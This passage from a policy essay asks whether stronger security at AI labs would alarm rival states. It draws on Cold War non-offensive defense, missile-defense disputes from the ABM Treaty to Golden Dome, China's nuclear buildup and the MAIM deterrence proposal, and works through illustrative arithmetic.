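The researchers mostly addressed their proposals to NATO, which never adopted them, but the Soviet Union partly adopted them. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Confining the military to defense as a route to disarmament*, recalls learning about the idea at a scientists' meeting in Budapest in 1986 and inviting Boserup and two colleagues to speak in Moscow the next year. In October 1987 the four of them wrote to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who replied favourably.

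Other papers went through a Soviet embassy attaché. *Beyond pleasant lunches* (Knight, 2026) describes how he took the West German analyst Lutz Unterseher to lunch in January 1987 and asked for unpublished work on restructuring armies. Unterseher correctly guessed that the attaché worked for the KGB, but decided that it would be good for peace if analysts in Moscow read the papers.

By 1988, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, officially held that both sides should keep only the forces they needed for defence, according to the political scientist Jack Snyder (1988). That December, Gorbachev (1988) told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people in two years without waiting for an agreement. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault landing and river-crossing units. The divisions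 that stayed would become "unambiguously defensive". Gorbachev promised to remove 5,000 tanks from those three countries. Von Hippel thinks Western experts had suggested removing 1,000.

The choice of units mattered more than the total number of troops withdrawn. The plan removed about 10% of the Soviet troops in Eastern Europe but more than 40% of the tank divisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*.

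Western observers mostly looked at the totals. The British minister William Waldegrave welcomed the cuts but noted that the Warsaw Pact would still have about 2.5 times as many tanks and artillery pieces as NATO, down from about three times (Hansard, 1988). The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988) called the reductions "encouraging but vague". Knight quotes an assessment from the week before the speech in which the CIA predicted bold Soviet moves of this kind and treated them as a challenge to the West.

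The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe followed in 1990. By von Hippel's count, it removed another 13,000 Warsaw Pact tanks and 4,000 NATO ones. It also let each side check the other's compliance. The American *Letter of Transmittal* describes intrusive inspections, both at declared sites and at others that inspectors could ask to see.

It is hard to say how much of this the researchers caused. Knight found no clear evidence that Andrei Kokoshin, the Soviet scholar most interested in non-offensive defense, ever briefed Gorbachev in person. Gorbachev also had a strong economic motive, since the military was taking 15 to 25% of Soviet output. But Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, argued that theories based on interests alone can't explain the specific content of the change. The need to save money better explains why Gorbachev wanted a smaller army than why he withdrew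 the river-crossing units.

The case is weaker evidence that defensive armies keep the peace. The Warsaw Pact collapsed soon after the announcement, so nobody found out how two non-offensive alliances would have behaved in a crisis.

### Mobility, counterattack and nuclear weapons

Critics objected that scattered infantry couldn't stop a fast attack or retake lost ground. Afheldt's own revised scheme of 1983 added a mobile armoured force. But an army mobile enough to defend itself this way can probably also attack, as the political scientist John Mearsheimer objected. Conetta and Knight (1990) took this objection seriously in *After Conventional Cuts* and favoured Unterseher's solution, the "spider and web". The web was a network of static infantry units that would supply mobile armoured units, the spiders, with intelligence and logistics. The armoured units would quickly lose much of their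 strength if they left the web.

In *Nonoffensive defense is overrated*, Flanagan doubted that a purely defensive army would deter anyone, because it could not retaliate. An attacker would risk only the forces it sent, and could regroup safely at home. Labs that rely entirely on locks have a similar problem, since a thief who fails can try again.

Flanagan also worried that the Soviet Union might return to its earlier behaviour. Science for Peace's reviewer replied that the Soviet Union would need longer to rebuild its offensive forces than NATO would need to adjust its defences.

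Nuclear weapons were a bigger gap in non-offensive defense. A country whose army couldn't invade its neighbour could still destroy its cities, and NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war. Møller accepted that nuclear deterrence would continue, but wanted small arsenals that didn't threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. The 1990 treaty didn't cover nuclear weapons. Non-offensive defense could make armies less frightening, but other agreements had to deal with nuclear weapons.

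### Which lab security measures would reassure a rival

The economist Dietrich Fischer, whom Spencer and Johansen also interviewed, thought that a country should defend only what other countries can defend at the same time. Two countries can both defend their borders, but they can't both control the same oil. Similarly, both can keep their AI secrets, but only one can keep the lead. An American official who justifies better security as a way to stay ahead of China makes it look more threatening than necessary. The Chinese reaction to Dario Amodei's September essay suggests that the explanation given for a security measure may matter as much as its design.

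The measures below would all fit Fischer's principle.

| Measure | Main cost | What a rival could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Locks that stop at the edge of the lab's own network | The lab can't erase or recover stolen files | Any law or policy against going further, but not that the lab obeys it |
| The same rules against every intruder | Less freedom to concentrate on the most dangerous one | The rules, and whether the lab enforces them against American companies |
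| Published security standards | Attackers learn what to expect | The standard itself, but compliance only through auditors it trusts |
| Security techniques shared with rivals | The rival's labs become harder to spy on | Everything it receives, by testing it |
| Staff vetting by conduct instead of nationality | More monitoring of everyone, and a risk of missing a spy who behaves normally | Hiring figures, and what its own citizens experience at the lab |

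A lab that confines its security work to its own network is less threatening to rivals, just as an army without river-crossing equipment is less threatening to its neighbors. But the lab's restraint is much harder to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers could hack a rival. A law against such hacking would help, since a lab that broke its promise to stay within its own network would then risk prosecution.

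If a lab applied the same security rules to everyone, a rival would see that the lab had reasons for them unrelated to that rival. One such reason is the contractors who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. The lab would also close any account harvesting its model's answers for distillation, whoever owned it. Excluding all Chinese companies is simpler to apply and catches some distillers earlier, but it also shows well-behaved Chinese customers that the lab considers them a threat.

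If labs in many countries followed the same published security standard, a rival that had mistaken security measures for a sign of greed could see that they are normal. The standard would cost little compared with the measures themselves, but it would not calm a rival that fears what they protect.

Publishing security measures need not help thieves much. Cryptographers have long held that a good system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A lab can announce that every request for access to the weights needs approval from two people, but keep their names secret. RAND's five security levels and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* are already public, so China can study what American labs are aiming for, although it can't check how far they have got.

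Sharing security techniques is the most reassuring measure because it can make both sides safer. Fischer called such measures "super-defensive" and gave the example of United Nations troops on a disputed border. An American lab might publish the design of a system that detects unusual transfers of model weights. Chinese labs could then better protect their unreleased models from criminals, who might use a stolen model against anyone. A Chinese lab might suspect a trap in a finished American product, but it could inspect a published design, much as Soviet analysts could judge Unterseher's papers for themselves.

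Sharing protections with Chinese labs could reduce fear in Beijing but increase it in Washington. If those labs became harder to spy on, American intelligence agencies would know less about their progress and might assume the worst.

Vetting by conduct means watching what people do with sensitive files. At Google, a system that flagged unusual copying might have identified Linwei Ding early, while suspicion based on nationality would have fallen equally on many innocent colleagues.

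Protective measures can also cause alarm if they are badly timed. Møller warned that if a country pulled its most offensive forces back from the border in peacetime, returning them during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack, even if the move was defensive. A lab that suddenly sealed itself off during a diplomatic crisis, or just before it trained a powerful new model, could cause similar alarm. It would do better to tighten its security early and at a steady pace.

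Afheldt's advice to scatter forces applies less well to AI labs. The easiest way to prevent theft is to keep few copies of the weights in a few heavily guarded places, even though this makes the project easier to destroy.

### What the locks protect

Unlike a fortress wall, the AI model behind it may be able to attack. Suppose state A in the last row of Møller's test develops a model that raises its offence from 6 to 10. State B's defence is 8, so B is no longer safe, even though A has not changed its security measures.

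B's safety depends on its own defence and A's offence. Weaker security at A's labs would change neither unless B stole the model as a result, and B could then use it to attack as well as to defend itself. Strengthening B's defence or limiting what A does with the model is therefore a better way to reassure B than weakening A's security.

A could strengthen B's defence by using its model to find flaws in widely used software and helping everyone repair them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing did this only in part, because it excluded Chinese and Russian companies. Chinese users of American software presumably benefited from the repairs, but Chinese companies got no help finding or repairing flaws in the software they write.

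Protection designed to reassure would have to rely mostly on limits on use, which are harder to make convincing than limits on tanks. Only filters separate Anthropic's public Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which shows that a company can restrict a dangerous model, but also that it could lift the restriction almost at once. The answer to Flanagan was that an enemy would see the Soviet Union rebuilding its offensive forces in time to react. That answer therefore doesn't work for AI. Unterseher's solution doesn't work either, because a model is just as capable on a foreign network as at home.

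Governments also have less incentive to renounce offensive uses of AI than Gorbachev had to give up tank divisions, which saved money. A model that is good at repairing software is usually good at breaking into it, so a government that renounced the offensive use would lose a capability it already had and save little money.

A more modest promise, not to train models specifically to attack foreign networks, might still help. Glaser distinguished offensive forces that a state needs for its own defence from those it could do without, and argued that even a careful adversary is more likely to see hostile intent in the optional ones. By the same reasoning, a rival might accept that any model that writes good code has some skill at hacking, but would find it much harder to accept one that a lab had specially trained for such attacks. The promise would leave the general capability in place but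 remove the part that is hardest to explain innocently.

Verification remains the weak point. Outside experts can test the model that a lab offers to the public, but they can't tell from this whether another version exists or how officials use it on a secret network. Arms inspectors in the 1990s could count tanks in a field, but inspectors checking how a state uses its AI would need access to the systems that the security measures protect. For now, labs can offer reassuring security measures more easily than governments can offer reassuring limits on how they use AI.

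### The Manchester Compact

A lab could adopt most of these measures without waiting for anyone else. Glaser noted that a purely defensive strategy has most of the advantages of cooperation even when one side adopts it alone. But independent checks would require some agreement between governments, and Britain has proposed a possible framework.

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

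The announcement doesn't mention the security of model weights, but the last two aims could cover it. Independent experts could confirm that a lab meets a published security standard and that its protective measures stop at its own network. China might accept a commitment to keep AI away from bad actors if the phrase meant criminals and terrorists, but probably not if it were a euphemism for China.

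Burnham has also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The offer would come close to what Fischer meant by a super-defensive measure if it extended to China and the standards included ways to secure a lab.

Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs both the United States and China. Chinese labs are unlikely to admit inspectors from a close American ally, and American labs would be reluctant to admit Chinese ones. The two governments might agree more easily on a common standard that each applied to its own labs, but each would then have to trust the other's inspectors.

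## Missile defense as a precedent

Interceptors are built to destroy missiles in flight, not to strike targets on the ground, yet governments have repeatedly treated a rival's interceptors as part of a plan to attack. Decades of treaties, speeches and archives show what those governments feared and how they responded. Missile defense therefore offers more evidence than any other precedent on whether protecting AI labs could alarm a rival.

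### The arithmetic of a small shield

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for stopping long-range missiles. Suppose it fires two at each incoming warhead and each has a 50% chance of hitting, which is not far from the system's record in tests. Both miss a quarter of the time. The 44 interceptors can engage 22 warheads, so on average they stop:

22 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 16.5 warheads

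A limited missile shield hardly matters if a rival launches all of its 300 warheads. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 90% of them on the ground, the rival has only 30 left to retaliate with, and the same shield stops more than half of those.

| What the rival launches | Warheads stopped | Warheads that get through | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full salvo of 300 | 16.5 | 283.5 | 6% |
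| 30 that survived a first strike | 16.5 | 13.5 | 55% |
| The same 30, each with one convincing decoy | 8.25 | 21.75 | 28% |

The shield is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first. An American president would still be reckless to rely on it, since 13 or 14 warheads could kill millions of people. But even a rival that doesn't think the United States is planning a first strike may worry that the shield makes one less suicidal.

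American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet interceptors in the early 1980s. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes their estimate that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in the interceptors against a full American attack but would value them against "a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack", meaning one that a Soviet first strike had already weakened.

A small missile defense can also provoke a large response. To get 30 warheads through again, the rival needs about 46 or 47 to survive the first strike. If 90% of its warheads are still destroyed on the ground, it has to build 165 more, or nearly four for every interceptor. It could instead hide or harden its missiles so that 15.5% survive rather than 10%, or add decoys, which cost much less than warheads.

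### Four disputes, from 1972 to 2017

In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building missile interceptors around Moscow and saw nothing threatening in them. Premier Alexei Kosygin told reporters in London in 1967 that their purpose was to save lives. That summer the American Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, warned him that the United States would respond by strengthening its offensive forces. In 1970 the United States began putting several warheads on each missile, partly to overwhelm the Soviet interceptors.

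In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the two countries banned nationwide shields and limited each side to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. They cut the limit to one site in 1974. The United States shut its only site in 1976, within months of completing it. Each country had in effect agreed to stay vulnerable so that the other would feel less need to arm. But both kept adding warheads through the 1970s, including the multiple warheads that Americans had justified by pointing to the Soviet shield.

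On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative, to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) said the United States sought no military superiority, but he acknowledged that a shield combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive. In the same speech he promised to modernise America's nuclear forces. Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, charged that the Americans wanted to be able to strike first and leave the Soviet Union unable to strike back, according to the Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

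Soviet actions were less dramatic than Andropov's words. Podvig found from a senior Soviet official's papers that military planners did not specifically consider the American programme until about 1985. That July the leadership approved a huge package of research on interceptors and space weapons. Most of the projects predated Reagan's speech, and the defence industry added nearly everything else it was doing in space, including the Mir space station, probably to secure funding for that work.

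By 1987 Soviet engineers had worked out cheaper countermeasures, such as decoys, gliding warheads, and missiles whose engines burned out before an interceptor could reach them. Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to the American programme and to pursue arms reductions. He found no evidence that Reagan's initiative added to the burden on the Soviet economy, although some historians credit it with helping to end the Cold War by threatening the Soviet Union with a race it couldn't afford. Podvig concludes that the initiative mostly hindered disarmament.

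In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, citing the danger from terrorists and "rogue states". Russian President Vladimir Putin called this a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russia's security. When the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But weeks earlier it had signed another treaty that cut both countries' deployed warheads by well over half.

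Russia's later reaction was harsher. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new weapons as a direct response to the American withdrawal (Lamb and Grego, 2026, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*). But governments can pass off old projects as new responses. In 2004 Russia tested a gliding warhead and presented it as part of its answer to American missile defense, although Podvig traces the project to 1987.

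The fourth dispute was over THAAD, an American system that shoots down shorter-range missiles as they descend, which South Korea agreed to host in July 2016. South Korea and the United States said it was for defence against North Korea, and its interceptors could not reach Chinese missiles on their way to America. China objected mainly to the radar. It feared that the radar could track Chinese missiles from close by and help American interceptors elsewhere to tell warheads from decoys. In the example above, a radar that could identify every decoy would raise the number of warheads stopped from about eight to 16 or 17.

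China punished South Korea rather than the United States. It halted group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors roughly halved in 2017. It also closed most of the supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, which had provided the land for THAAD, officially for fire safety violations. That October the two governments agreed to repair relations. South Korea kept the THAAD battery but said it was not considering more and would not join the American missile defense network or a military alliance with the United States and Japan.

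### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a shield, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. Lamb and Grego point out that the order also calls for ways to destroy missiles before launch. The programme combines a shield with the means of attack, and Reagan had warned that this combination could look aggressive.

Its official aims have since narrowed. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, gave priority to stopping attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on American leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, will use newer technologies. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors,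 and flight tests are due to start in 2027.

Guetlein put the programme's cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system able to do everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon has refused to brief even the CBO on its plans, so Chinese and Russian planners are unlikely to believe that its aims are more modest than the order's.

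In May 2025 China and Russia jointly condemned the programme as deeply destabilising, and later that month China's Foreign Ministry urged the United States to give it up. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling it a sovereign American matter. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the limits in New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian nuclear forces, for a year after it expired, but warned that American plans for missile defense, especially interceptors in space, could undo the offer. The treaty expired in February 2026, and Russia is now legally free to load more warheads onto its existing missiles.

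Lamb and Grego see no prospect of an effective shield against long-range missiles, but they expect that trying to build one will speed up the arms race, because rivals plan for what a shield might become as well as what it can do now. Their reasoning is plausible for weapons that take a decade to build. So far the evidence is mostly statements and tests of weapons that Russia was already developing. For example, Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile in October 2025, but Putin had announced it in 2018. Independent estimates of China's arsenal rose only from about 600 to about 620 warheads in the programme's first year, though a 2025 decision to build more would hardly show up yet.

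### What drove China's nuclear buildup

China had about 290 warheads in 2019. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that it now has about 620 and that its arsenal is the fastest-growing in the world. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. It once projected about 1,500 by 2035 but has left that figure out of its recent reports. Even 1,500 would be less than half of the current American stockpile.

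*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) makes the best case that American missile defense helped cause this growth. Drawing on Chinese-language sources, Zhang argues that China has always sized its nuclear force against its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and in 2015 and 2016 they decided how large the new force would be. They worried above all that American weapons could destroy most of China's missiles on the ground and interceptors could stop the rest.

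Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that such military calculations were the main cause, and gives four reasons:

- China did not greatly expand its arsenal after Reagan's announcement in 1983 or the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and American missile defense has improved only gradually since.
- China has built hundreds of silos, but manoeuvrable missiles or better decoys would be a cheaper way to get past interceptors.
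- Many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the buildup, and some still can't explain its military purpose.
- When foreign researchers found the silos, Chinese state media said they were windmills. If American interceptors had been the reason, Beijing could have said so and put pressure on Washington.

The timing is a strong argument against any theory that a shield automatically provokes a buildup. But it fits Zhang's account fairly well, at least for 1983, when China regarded the United States as almost an ally. The point about silos is weaker. In the example above, a shield matters only because a first strike has already destroyed most of the missiles, so a country can respond to a shield by making a first strike harder. Some 320 new silos would do that by giving an attacker many more targets. Beijing's denials could also have other explanations. Zhao thinks China wanted to deflect foreign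 pressure and buy time.

Zhao's own explanation for the buildup is political. China's leaders since Mao have valued nuclear weapons for the status they bring, and in 2016 Xi Jinping called them a "strategic pillar" of China's standing as a great power. That motive has lasted for 60 years, so it can't by itself explain why the buildup began around 2020. Zhao adds that Xi expected the United States to become more hostile as China caught up with it, and believed a bigger arsenal would make Americans treat China with more respect. As relations worsened in 2021, Xi told the armed forces to speed up the buildup.

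American conventional weapons may have mattered as much as interceptors. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan 2023) found that Chinese strategists increasingly believed these weapons threatened China's nuclear forces. The strategists also feared that the United States might use a few low-yield nuclear weapons in a war it was losing. This explanation is largely compatible with the one based on missile defense, because accurate conventional missiles are another way to reduce 300 warheads to 30, few enough for a small shield to matter.

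Taiwan gives China a less defensive motive for expanding its arsenal. If China attacked the island, a larger arsenal might discourage the United States from threatening to use nuclear weapons, or from intervening at all. Zhao links the Chinese military's growing interest in controlling escalation partly to tensions over Taiwan. An arsenal built to deter the United States over Taiwan could reflect greed, fear or both. *China's Nuclear Threat Perceptions* (Haynes 2016) also considers the threats China perceives from nuclear powers other than the United States.

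Arithmetic can't settle the argument, because nobody outside the Chinese government knows what share of China's warheads its planners assume would survive a first strike, or how many interceptors they expect to face in 2035. If 10% would survive, offsetting 44 interceptors would take 165 more warheads, about half of the increase since 2019. If only 5% would survive, it would take 330 more, the whole increase.

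Missile defense was probably one cause of China's buildup, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the main one. Zhang and Zhao agree that China's leaders lived with American advances in missile defense for decades without a comparable response, then expanded the arsenal after they had come to see the United States as their chief opponent. This history matters more for AI labs than whether missile defense was the main cause.

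### Locks as interceptors

Applied to AI labs, the comparison looks like this.

| Nuclear weapons | AI labs |
|---|---|
| Shield: interceptors | Locks, vetting and secrecy that keep a rival out |
| First strike: destroying most of the rival's missiles | Using a much better model to cripple the rival's networks or armed forces |
| Retaliation: launching the missiles that survive | Copying the model, catching up or sabotaging the leader's project in time to resist |
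| The rival's answer: more warheads, decoys | More computing power, harder spying |

Some strategists follow the logic of the ABM Treaty and propose that states deliberately keep each other's AI projects open to sabotage.

The four disputes suggest which security measures at AI labs would alarm rivals most. Rivals objected to interceptors because of the offensive weapons that went with them, and a lab's security measures would likewise look worse alongside a hacking unit. In the dispute over THAAD in South Korea, China objected more to the radar than to the interceptors. The closest equivalent at an AI lab would be security monitoring that also let American intelligence agencies see into Chinese networks. The THAAD dispute also shows that a real threat from a third party may not reassure a rival. China didn't accept North Korea as a sufficient reason for the radar, and it might not accept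 criminals as a sufficient reason for secrecy at a lab that works with the Pentagon.

Nuclear history also supports the worry that cautious planners overestimate their rivals. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a number China still hasn't reached.

Unlike securing an AI lab, missile defense directly weakens a rival's ability to retaliate. If OpenAI made its weights impossible to steal tomorrow, China's missiles would work as well as they do today, and the United States would have just as much reason not to attack. Better security could affect China's nuclear deterrent only by protecting a model that threatened it, for example by finding submarines or breaking into the systems that control the missiles. A state worried about that could harden those systems whether or not it could steal the model. Losing the chance to steal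 a model is also different from losing an arsenal, because the thief could never be sure that the theft would succeed.

AI leads may also be too brief for the comparison to hold. An interceptor can stay useful for decades, but a model may lose its advantage in months. Suppose the leader would need six months to turn a new model into a decisive military advantage. A rival that could steal the model within two months would be safe. If strong security prevented the theft and the rival needed 12 months to build its own model, it would be in danger for six months. But if it needed only four months, it would be safe even without the theft, so the leader's security would not have endangered it.

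*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop much of it, and that it is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a precedent can still be useful where the two cases differ, because it may show what won't work.

The 1972 ABM Treaty limited missile defenses, and each side could check the other's compliance because satellites could see the launch sites and large radars that a nationwide shield would need. Satellites can't see whether a lab requires two people to approve access to its model weights. A treaty that limited lab security would also expose labs in both countries to criminals and to every other government. The ABM Treaty hardly had this problem, since few other countries owned missiles that could reach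 Moscow or Washington.

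## Whether secure labs remove a check on the leader

A state close to building superintelligence might hold back for fear that its rivals would sabotage the project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. If MAIM works, security that shuts out every rival would remove that restraint on the leader.

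### How sabotage could restrain a leader

The argument starts from the premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. Rivals that believe this will interfere before the leader finishes, starting with small steps and taking stronger ones if the project continues. A leader that expects this has less reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will end up in this situation by default, and deny that describing it is a call to attack anyone.

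Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that AI projects are badly exposed. The data centres are too big and give off too much heat to fit easily underground, a few suppliers make the best hardware, and most labs have lax security. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a lab needs to stay competitive.

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next. A small lead could then grow very quickly.

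MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. A saboteur can therefore remain anonymous, but it must be able to see the project and damage it, and better security makes both harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* draws a parallel with the ABM Treaty, which kept each superpower exposed to the other's missiles, and warns that even rumours of a hardened facility could alarm rivals.

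### Closed to thieves and open to rivals

The same paper says labs should protect their weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says this approach would require security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from getting the technology, but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. That research agenda comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a global halt to dangerous AI development.

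MAIM requires lab security of roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* therefore advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race not to pursue SL5. The leading American labs are at or below SL3, so their current security happens to be close to what MAIM requires.

It would be hard to leave a lab open to sabotage by a rival state without also exposing it to theft and to other attackers. A state with enough access to disrupt a model may also have enough access to copy it. A lab also can't choose which states get in, so if China can, North Korea may be able to as well. And as AI models get better at hacking, criminals will be able to do what only intelligence services can do now. Defences that kept those criminals out would also hinder China.

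Securing the leader's model weights could even make sabotage more attractive. Delaney points out that a follower able to steal the leader's models late in the race might never fall far enough behind to need sabotage, although China's shortage of chips might keep it behind even with the same models. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

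A lab that protected its weights perfectly would still occupy a large, visible building and depend on a vulnerable supply chain. A rival would keep some ability to stop it, but only by more violent means, because security against covert interference removes the mildest forms of pressure first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if covert sabotage became infeasible, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attack. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its opponent was training a dangerous model there.

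Inspection could replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tracking where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. In principle, inspectors could report only whether a lab had broken an agreed limit and keep its methods secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that researchers still need to work out how to do this.

For MAIM to be stable, rivals have to notice a forbidden project and stop it before it succeeds:

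time to notice + time to respond < time to succeed

Suppose a secret project takes six months. If a rival needs two months to notice it and two more to respond, the rival acts in time. If tighter security at the lab raises those times to five months and three months, the rival is two months too late. But if inspectors could spot the project within a month, the rival would need at most four months, one for detection and three to respond. A well-protected lab could therefore leave the check on the leader in place, provided that it admitted inspectors and that rivals could still act on what they found.

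*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance planes over each other's territory, as a precedent for this kind of openness. It also raises the possibility of banning data centres in bunkers and on submarines. States will not accept such terms without a strong reason, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would give them one. Nuclear history partly supports this view. According to Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

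### The danger of announcing security in advance

Even if hardened labs would be safer for everyone once the work was finished, the period before that could be dangerous. Suppose a rival is sure that the leader's project will do it 100 units of harm. Sabotage would cost the rival 30 units, including the expected retaliation. It has a 60% chance of working now but will have only a 20% chance after the leader hardens its labs. The value of sabotage to the rival is:

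Now: 0.60 × 100 − 30 = 30

After hardening: 0.20 × 100 − 30 = −10

A rival that learns of the leader's plan to secure its labs has a reason to attack before the work is finished. The leader may have announced the plan to discourage attacks, and it would do so in the long run, but it encourages them until the labs are secure.

A rival that isn't sure a project is dangerous has more to lose by acting early. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that the project threatens it and expects to know for certain in a year, when there will still be time to act. If it waits, it can avoid sabotaging a project that turns out not to threaten it.

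| | Sabotage now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| The leader doesn't harden | 0.6 × 60 − 30 = 6 | 0.6 × (60 − 30) = 18 |
| The leader will have hardened within a year | 0.6 × 60 − 30 = 6 | 0 (sabotage no longer pays) |

Without hardening, the rival does better to wait and find out more about the project. Hardening that is on the way takes away that time, so the rival does better to attack, even though the project has a 40% chance of being harmless. This change doesn't require the rival to become greedier or more frightened.

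With the same numbers, if the rival saw only a 30% chance of danger, sabotage now would be worth −12, and announcing better security would not provoke an attack. The rival attacks early only if it thinks the danger is more likely than not. This suggests that hardening is safest well before rivals believe superintelligence is close, so a leader should do it then. Delaney similarly advises people who prefer an American race to MAIM that data centres should be hardened pre-emptively.

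The type of security matters too. A rule that two people must approve access to the weights would do little to protect a data centre from disruption. If the rule cut the chance of successful sabotage only from 60% to 55%, sabotage later would still be worth 25 to a rival sure of the danger, who would have little reason to hurry. Moving the whole project into a bunker would give the rival much more reason to hurry.

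Sabotage can be tempting even without a deadline. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Repeated dealings could change this, but a state that expects its rival to win outright may not count on another round.

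### The critics and the replies

Jason Ross Arnold, who elsewhere calls for military-grade security at the labs, doubts that states can see enough of each other's work for MAIM to function. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss a real bid for dominance, or mistake normal activity for one and sabotage it.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one in ten large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and a rival's spies flag 80% of those bids but also 20% of ordinary projects. Out of 100 projects, they would flag eight bids and 18 ordinary projects, so most sabotage would hit ordinary projects. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 2%, about four in five flagged projects would be real bids.

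Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least encourages states to improve visibility. That is a fair point, but the kind of security that Arnold and others want would reduce visibility unless it came with inspections.

Critics also say that nobody knows which activity would justify sabotage. AI improves gradually, and Delaney notes that a leader could expand its computing power in small steps, none alarming enough to provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as a red line and argue that vague threats can work too. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the exact limit.

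Recursion is a less useful red line if it happens too fast. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), argued that it might take only days or weeks. They answer that most projections have it taking months or years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if it proved faster. Gradual automation causes a different problem because labs already use AI in their research, and a rival would have to judge when people had stopped contributing anything important.

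Another objection is that sabotage might only delay the leader. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a state that stops voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. If the project is worth 100 to the leader and sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping it, carrying on is worth 50 before costs. The leader should give up only if the remaining work and the defences cost more than 50. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might carry on, but point out that paying for those defences would leave less for research.

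Sabotage can cause a useful delay, but saboteurs may not be able to repeat it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether they would run out of options as each side used its methods and strengthened its defences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence through sabotage to be temporary because hardware and methods keep improving.

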